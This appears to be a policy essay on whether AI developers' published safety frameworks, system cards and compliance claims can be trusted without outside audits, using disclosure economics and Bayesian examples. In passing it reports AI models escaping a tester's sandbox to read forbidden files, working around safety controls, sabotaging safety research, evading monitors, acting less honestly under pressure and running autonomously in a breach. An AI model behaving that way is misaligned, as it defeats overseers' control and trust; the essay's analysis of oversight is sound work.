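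OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

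The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier, less capable model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

On OpenAI's reading, a mandatory safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had placed this ability among its "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

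The available test results don't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it solved none. Improved autonomy may still fall short of long-range autonomy, and there is no agreed measure for telling when a model has reached it.

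OpenAI also treated the two halves of its condition differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high level for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it relied on the fact that the capability had not been demonstrated. The case for the disputed safeguards would have been much stronger if OpenAI had applied the same precaution to both.

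An outside inspector with full access could have established which safeguards were running and what the tests showed, but someone would also have needed the authority to decide what the clause meant. In practice that was OpenAI, which was bound by the clause.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The OpenAI models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*).

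Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but pointed out that the definition refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough to meet it. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it thought the models met the definition. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a different model, Astra, as the first the company had designated critical, which implies that it had not rated the models in the breach critical.

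No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and when it sued OpenAI in November, the suit was over the Hugging Face breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI created, so a court could probably decide it without interpreting "in conjunction with".

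### Why frameworks need to change

OpenAI called the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "a living document." There is good reason to keep a framework open to revision, because tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced or extended its cybersecurity tests for this reason. A framework that bound a company to the tests of 2023 could force it to keep running tests that every new model passes, while newer dangers went unexamined.

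Companies also learn which rules were badly designed. Naver, a South Korean developer, promised to reassess its systems whenever their performance increased sixfold. It later adopted separate criteria for context, use and impact, which might track danger better than a single measure of performance. Zhu's method still counts this as a weakening because the original commitment to regular assessment became looser. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how many revisions made the public less safe.

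Some promises depend on what competitors do. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped several commitments to pause on its own, saying that it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but achievable, and that the industry needed to deal with some risks collectively. Critics can reject that reasoning, but Anthropic announced and explained the change. If companies expected punishment for every promise they loosened, they would have a reason to make vaguer promises.

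A company often has the strongest motive to revise a rule when the rule is about to restrict it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. According to Free Press Journal, the company said it was applying tougher safeguards than before and had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These steps are burdensome and count in OpenAI's favour. Readers can judge whether the rewritten framework is stricter than the old one only by comparing the two.

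California's law already requires developers to justify a material change to their frameworks within thirty days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with the kind of general description that left a third of the changes only partially announced. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the duty to explain has not obviously made revisions easier to follow.

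Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline automatically shows every edit, but it doesn't show whether an edit tightens or loosens a commitment, and a company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. Adding a short note beside each material change would address both problems, and would take little work for a document of a few dozen pages.

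Readers also need access to the old versions. Anthropic's second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic withdrew the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the changelog against the texts. Developers should also publish new interpretations of a framework the way they publish changes to its wording. If OpenAI had published its reading of the autonomy clause as a dated amendment some weeks before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could have contested that reading before the company relied on it.

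None of this would stop a company from openly weakening its framework. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its high-risk threshold. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level, and Meta's public changelog records the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Whether the new rule is adequate depends on how well the safeguards hold up against attack, which a changelog can't show.

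## What system cards and risk reports can show

A system card contains several kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence. It reports test scores, which another team could in principle measure again. It may also include a description of how the company worked and the company's conclusions that the model falls below a dangerous threshold and that the safeguards are strong enough. Those conclusions may be unsound even if the scores are accurate.

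Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, includes all four kinds. Anthropic trained a single model and released it in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users.

| Kind of statement | Example from the card | What a reader would need to check it | What the card supplies |
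|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks | The tasks, the scoring rules, the exact model version and its settings | The scores, the level Anthropic considers notable, and the names of the organisations that helped build the tasks |
| Description of process | Outside evaluators' input contributes to launch decisions | Minutes and correspondence, ideally from a case where the input changed a decision | The statement, and accounts of some of the evaluators' work |
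| Threshold judgement | The model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons | A rule, fixed in advance, for turning results into a verdict | Results, a list of the model's weaknesses and the company's reasoning |
| Safeguard claim | Protections keep the risk of a biological catastrophe low | The results of determined attacks on the protections | A list of the protections and a reference to the latest risk report |

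### Scores and processes

The virology tasks test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored above that on both tasks. The company describes the tasks without publishing them, which is sensible because they could help an attacker, but readers have to take the scores on trust.

Small changes to a test can affect scores as much as changes to the model. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and it is probably right, since every score was far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But someone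 comparing cards from different months could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. Readers can see the problem here only because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

It is also hard to tell which model produced which score. Anthropic writes in its summary of the risk findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biology scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is good practice, since it shows what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards. But in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it mislabeled charts of Fable's results as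 Mythos's in three sections.

Some descriptions of process commit the company to more than others. Anthropic describes one exercise in enough detail for a critic to find fault with it. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The statement that outside evaluators' input "contributes" to launch decisions is much weaker. It would be true whether an evaluator had once delayed a launch or a manager had read the evaluator's report and ignored it.

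### Threshold judgements and safeguard claims

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 has reached the lower one, which covers known weapons, but assumes it has as a precaution. Readers therefore don't have to check whether the model has reached that threshold and can focus on whether the safeguards work.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach it. The evidence was mixed. No expert rated the model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and the median rating from the biologists was 2 out of 4. Reviewers also found errors of scale, and some dose figures turned out to be guesses. But in the crop disease exercise, the graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist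 teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

Anthropic's verdict and a more worried one are both reasonable readings of these results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision on biology but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, readers can't check the verdict, even if they can check every result.

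A test of political influence campaigns raises a similar problem. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and because the test's targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the second would have applied equally to a reassuring score.

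OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results could have affected the decision, but not what score would have affected it.

The dispute over automated research shows how much can depend on a threshold judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for its automated research threshold is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz objects that METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times only days before the November card. He also cites an estimate of 1.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which includes a doubling.

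Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's figure referred to a more advanced internal model. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI, so only part of it counts towards the threshold.

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, however, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. In it, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The card and the filing can both be accurate, because the card covers one model and the threshold also counts expected progress. But someone who read only the card would have been wrong about whether the company met the threshold.

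The credibility of a claim about safeguards depends on how hard people tried to defeat them. Anthropic reports in the September card that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one of the most dangerous ways to bypass the model's protections. This finding is much more reassuring if skilled attackers searched for months than if a few people tried for an afternoon.

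Anthropic's claim about the next release is harder to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Customers who notice fewer refusals can't easily tell whether the model has become better at recognising harmless requests or is letting more dangerous ones through. Finding out would require running the same attacks against both versions. This matters because the safeguards are what allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone, as the company writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

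Risk reports make such conclusions easier to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case that misaligned models pose little risk on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the limitations, that this claim could be wrong. A critic can therefore challenge a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

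Anthropic updates this argument with each new system card. In the September card, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. Mowshowitz likes the approach but fears that it encourages the company to keep relying on an old argument by dismissing one small change after another.

### What better reporting would add

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, compare the evidence readers need with what companies usually publish. They divide safety claims into five types:

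- For a harmlessness score, such as the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, companies typically withhold the prompts and their instructions to the raters.
- For a claim that training made a model less toxic, they almost never release the reward model, which scored the answers during training, or the software that ran the evaluation.
- For a summary of red teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, they almost never publish the protocol or explain why they chose a particular threshold.
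- For a claim that a model resists jailbreaks, they keep the jailbreaks secret and leave out the scoring rules.
- For an overall conclusion that risk is low, they describe the method vaguely and rely on internal testers.

The researchers call this pattern an "evidential inversion", because readers can check trivial claims more easily than important ones. The ratings behind it are the researchers' own broad judgements, so they support the general tendency better than any exact ranking. The September card does better than the pattern suggests in one respect, because Anthropic printed the full scales its red teamers used and each expert's individual ratings.

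Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. A company would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that would be dangerous, it would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If even that were impossible, it could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or safe to release. The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives companies a reason to disclose their evidence without forcing them to publish dangerous material. But the proposal would apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not to system cards, which companies publish themselves.

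STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about tests in their model reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, developers explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how well people did on the same tasks. A reader could then tell whether a low score was due to a weak model or inadequate testing.

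In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gathers published results and automatically flags missing information. They applied it to more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The tool works from shared databases, so a setting that a developer published elsewhere could count as missing.

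The more worrying finding is how rarely anyone repeats a test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences will come from different settings, which better reporting would reveal. But a single published score evidently isn't a reliable guide to what a second tester would find.

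Better reporting can't reveal a test that a company ran and never mentioned, and it can't make a poor test meaningful. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening used by gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that high scores would mean the designs worked in a real laboratory. Even a perfect description of that test wouldn't remove this doubt, nor would it make the results meaningful if the model had recognised the test and behaved differently.

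### Outside findings in a company's card

A finding from an independent evaluator usually deserves more weight than the company's own result, because the evaluator has less reason to want good news. It loses some of that extra weight when the company chooses which findings to publish. Suppose a company hires five evaluators, and each is as likely to report good news as bad, however safe the model is. There is about a 97% chance that at least one report will be favourable. Readers would learn almost nothing from a card that quoted only that report. Listing every evaluator and their main conclusions would fix this, even if the details stayed secret.

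An unfavourable finding is more convincing because the company had a motive to leave it out. Anthropic included one in the June card for Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

A developer's summary of an outside evaluation can be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic wrote in the September card that METR's testing produced findings "consistent with" its view that the risk from automated research was low. METR later published a fuller opinion on the company's August risk report, which covered slightly earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed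 the company's early warning threshold. "Consistent with" could accurately describe the agreement about catastrophic risk while leaving out the view about the threshold.

An evaluator who publishes separately can correct this impression, but may still be unable to show the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors develop AI faster. Readers therefore have to decide whether to trust METR's judgement on such points without being able to check it.

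Some distortions are simply mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The next day, it corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report, and removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Readers could catch errors in a developer's account of an evaluator's findings if evaluators always published their own reports.

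### Scorecards built on public documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Vishwarupe and colleagues report an average score of 40 in the 2025 edition. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM came first with 95, although it had not published the full safety framework it promised at Seoul. The index measures openness, so a high score doesn't show that a company has planned for severe risks.

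Wang, Huang and colleagues examined promises more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

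The eleven companies that scored zero may have protected their models without publishing how, since security teams often keep their defences secret from attackers. A company with excellent security that published nothing would score zero, as would one with no security. A company with mediocre security and a detailed web page could score higher than either.

The Future of Life Institute's index partly avoids this problem by also surveying companies, although they can decline to answer. Silence is only weak evidence of carelessness, since careful companies also have legal and competitive reasons to keep quiet. Scorecards are most useful for identifying what a company hasn't disclosed, so that somebody with more access knows what to ask.

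### Late cards and bad news

Companies have sometimes released a model before its card, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published the card in August.

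Customers were already using all three companies' models, and the companies themselves had chosen the labels "experimental" and "not a frontier model", though they may have tested the models properly. A card can also leave out part of a product line. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

Recent cards contain a good deal of bad news, and the companies deserve credit for publishing it. Anthropic disclosed in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's restricted environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. In rare cases, it had also worked around safety controls inside the company. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed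 significant risks given that model's abilities, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Disclosures of bad results are less useful when they are hard to find. Simula's researchers compared Anthropic's June card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They thought that Anthropic had placed serious safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline, and they found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was more direct in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that the company used the opening overview of the GPT-6.2 card to disclose that both models had become easier to jailbreak before it adjusted them, and that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests.

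## The argument that published documents can replace outside checks

The case for relying on published documents doesn't assume that AI companies are unusually honest. It assumes that dishonesty is hard to hide and expensive to attempt. At its strongest, the substitution claim rests on four premises:

1. The documents cover whatever determines whether a developer is controlling its risks.
2. Readers can recognise false statements, or the truth will come out eventually.
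3. A company loses more than it gains by lying or by making empty promises.
4. Outside verification would add less than it costs.

If the first three claims are true, outsiders can trust what they read, and an inspector would mostly confirm it. The fourth could be true even if the others were false, because inspectors might be useless or too expensive. In that case, published documents would be the best evidence available, but they still wouldn't be reliable.

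### Who has argued for transparency first

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made an early version of this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that the public knew too little about frontier AI. They wanted developers to announce major new capabilities when they first observed them, and to publish their safety cases and the principles they trained models to follow. Scientists and the public would read the safety cases and point out mistakes, but the safety cases would not need regulators' approval.

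Anthropic came closer to the full substitution claim in July 2025. The company's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that large developers publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* adds that an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and that companies would have 30 days to correct them. Companies could redact trade secrets and dangerous details with a brief justification for each redaction. The proposal included no outside inspection. Anthropic argued that evaluation methods become outdated within months, so rigid government standards would do harm. It described the proposal as an interim step while governments, companies and researchers worked out better standards.

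Eleven months later, Anthropic had changed its position. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing so quickly that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers certify their compliance to a government agency every year, but added that "self-assessment is not enough". Each large developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review of them. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

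Ball has moved in the same direction. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he compared the new state laws to a rule that made Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. By June, in *What Should Be Done*, also published there, he was proposing that private bodies audit developers against their own frameworks. He still supports the state transparency laws, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball has interests on both sides. He has advised organisations that promote audits or could profit from them, and he was about to join OpenAI when he made the June proposal.

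The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants less disclosure than any of these proposals call for. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it suggests that developers publish a short list of "AI model facts", such as who built the model, what it is for and which languages it supports. The firm worries that longer disclosures would burden start-ups more than large companies. Nothing on the list would help a reader judge whether a developer was controlling severe risks, so the proposal is an argument for limited regulation and gives little support to the claim that published documents can replace outside checks.

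California's reliance on documents was partly a political compromise. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. By early September 2026 the state had passed another law, creating a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test models before release (Albergotti, 2026, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*). A federal proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* also combines published plans with outside audits.

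### Why silence can be bad news

The best theoretical support for relying on documents comes from the economics of disclosure. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many each box holds and can't lie, but may say nothing or make a vague statement such as "at least six".

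A seller with a box of 100 apples will say so, because buyers will pay more. Buyers can therefore conclude that any box whose seller doesn't say this holds at most 99. A seller with 99 apples then has a reason to say so too, since buyers would otherwise assume there might be fewer. The same reasoning applies to every lower number, until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from speaking. Buyers treat "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven". Sellers therefore disclose everything, even without competitors or a law requiring it.

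In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If this reasoning applied to AI developers, it would largely establish that their documents cover what matters. If a company published its biology results but left out its cybersecurity results, readers would assume the cybersecurity results were terrible, because any company with better results would publish them. Governments would need to ban lying, but they wouldn't need to send inspectors to look for omissions.

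The result depends on conditions that often don't hold in frontier AI. One is that readers know the company has the information. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores safer, and readers think there is a 50% chance that the company ran it. A company that publishes no score may have a bad one or none at all. Readers who reason correctly will treat its model as if it had scored about 41, the average across both possibilities. Any company that scored below 41 therefore does better by not publishing. Requiring developers to list every test they run would prevent them from concealing bad scores this way, but only if someone could check that the list was complete.

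Unlike a seller of apples, a developer may also stay silent to protect dangerous or commercially valuable details. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a paragraph was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

In its 2026 framework, Anthropic says that a redacted risk report should let a member of the public reach a conclusion about the overall level of risk similar to that of someone with access to all the company's information. A report that met this standard would satisfy the premise about coverage. But only someone who had seen the rest of the information could tell whether the report met it, so Anthropic also proposes that the independent evaluator assess whether the redactions were appropriate.

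A more radical solution would be for developers to publish nearly everything. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that complete openness about research would make rules for AI much simpler to write and enforce. It would also make selective disclosure harder, but it would give up much of the secrecy that companies and governments consider necessary for security. None of the transparency proposals above goes nearly that far.

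### When readers can't check

Grossman's result also requires that buyers can easily check what the seller says. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor's claim is hard to check, partly because nobody has defined "best". A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong is more like the doctor's claim.

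Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that listeners can't check. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, one party knows the truth and sends a message to another, who then decides what to do. If every company wanted to look as safe as possible, safe and unsafe companies would send the same reassuring message, and readers would learn nothing from it.

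If the company's interests partly overlap with its readers', it can convey some information, but only vaguely. Suppose a company's true level of safety lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the company wants readers to believe it is 0.05 safer than it is. Readers can't take an exact figure at face value, because the company would inflate it. In the most informative equilibrium of the model, the company can credibly place itself in one of only three bands: below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The top band is the widest, so readers can't tell an excellent company from a mediocre one. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers can't learn anything from what it says.

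Outsiders can usually check some of the statements in a safety document by testing the product. A law against false statements makes it riskier to lie about the rest, but somebody still has to discover the lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves detection to journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

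These can work, and some false statements will come to light after an accident, but for severe risks that may be too late. Other false statements may never surface, because if a company skips a test and the model it releases turns out to be harmless, no one is hurt and has reason to complain. Ball also notes that safety policies are unavoidably ambiguous, and that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex took place on the internet because no trusted institution existed to settle it. Because of this ambiguity, outsiders may know exactly what a company did and still disagree about whether its statement was false.

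### What a statement of compliance is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a company's statement should change a reader's mind. The answer depends on how often a company that kept its commitment would make the statement, compared with one that broke it:

P(kept | statement) = P(kept) × P(statement | kept) / [P(kept) × P(statement | kept) + P(broken) × P(statement | broken)]

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a company kept a particular commitment. Suppose also that the company would claim to have kept it 98% of the time if it had, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. After reading that claim, the reader should be 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.270), or about 72%, confident, an increase of less than two percentage points.

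Suppose an independent auditor would give a favourable report on 95% of companies that kept the commitment and 20% of those that broke it. A favourable audit would raise the reader's confidence from 70% to about 92%. All these inputs are invented, and different ones would give different results.

| Assumptions | Confidence after the company's statement | Confidence after a favourable audit |
|---|---|---|
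| As above | 72% | 92% |
| The reader begins at 30% | 32% | 67% |
| The reader begins at 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Half of companies that broke the commitment claim to have kept it | 82% | 92% |
| The auditor passes 70% of companies that broke the commitment | 72% | 76% |

Someone who already trusts a company gains little from either its published documents or an outside audit, which may be why insiders sometimes find audits pointless. A lenient audit is also barely more informative than the company's own account.

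For the company's statement to be as informative as the audit in the first row, companies that broke the commitment would have to claim compliance no more than about 21% of the time. Penalties could deter false claims, but only when the company knows they are false. Suppose senior managers are unaware of half of all breaches, and penalties deter every deliberate lie. Companies would still sincerely claim compliance in 49% of the cases where they had broken the commitment, and their statements would raise the reader's confidence only to 82%. An auditor could find breaches that the managers had missed.

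A company's failure to claim compliance is more informative than a claim of compliance. On the original assumptions, it should lower the reader's confidence that the company complied from 70% to 32%. Requiring explicit certification therefore has some value even without inspectors, because a company that knows it broke its commitment must either lie or attract suspicion.

### Whether lying pays

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*F*) exceeds what the company gains by cheating (*G*), or *p* × *F* > *G*.

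Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million if the chance of being caught were 50%, $500 million if it were 10%, and $5 billion if it were 1%. A gain of this size is plausible. Ball notes in *What Should Be Done* that developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which wouldn't outweigh a $50 million gain even if the state caught every offender.

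A developer caught lying can lose business as well as pay a fine. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality to protect the good profits they expect to earn later. If exposure would cost the developer $400 million in lost business, a fine of just over $100 million would deter it from lying at a 10% chance of detection.

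The threat of losing customers works best when customers experience the quality of what they buy. Programmers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they can't tell if staff skipped a test for biological risks. Even if they found out, they might not leave, because the danger falls mainly on people who aren't customers.

The companies' record is also discouraging. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The group campaigns for stricter rules, and a company that openly loosens a promise isn't lying. Still, if concern for reputation didn't hold these companies to their commitments, it is hard to rely on that concern to keep their statements honest. A company can also make promises too vague to break, which bring good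 publicity without the risk of a penalty.

Whistleblowers can considerably increase the chance of detection. Anthropic designed its 2025 proposal partly for this purpose. The proposal would make it illegal to lie about compliance, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported such a lie. If ten employees knew about a skipped test and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40%. The penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain would then fall from $500 million to about $125 million.

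But employees' decisions are not independent, because they work for the same managers and may own shares in the same company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) says that staff may keep quiet even when an outside reviewer asks them directly, because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper also cites evidence that groups can become dishonest when their members share a reward, which at an AI developer might be a successful release or a rising valuation.

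An auditor who detected 80% of breaches, as in the Bayesian example, would reduce the necessary penalty to $62.5 million. Penalties deter more when companies expect to be checked, so governments that want to rely on them have another reason to want audits.

### What outside review costs

Homewood and colleagues favour outside reviews of whether developers follow their frameworks, but they take the drawbacks seriously. The worst is probably the risk of leaks. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights, and a thief or hostile government could use that knowledge. The researchers cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers suppliers of all kinds, so it doesn't measure the risk from auditors specifically.

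Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers vet reviewers, log every file they open, divide sensitive material among them and have them read it in supervised rooms. A secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where auditors can analyse material without taking it away, could reduce the risk further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens describing this approach as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

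Homewood and colleagues point out that the company could also limit what it shows the reviewer. This is the easiest protection against leaks, but a review of files the company picked only demonstrates compliance.

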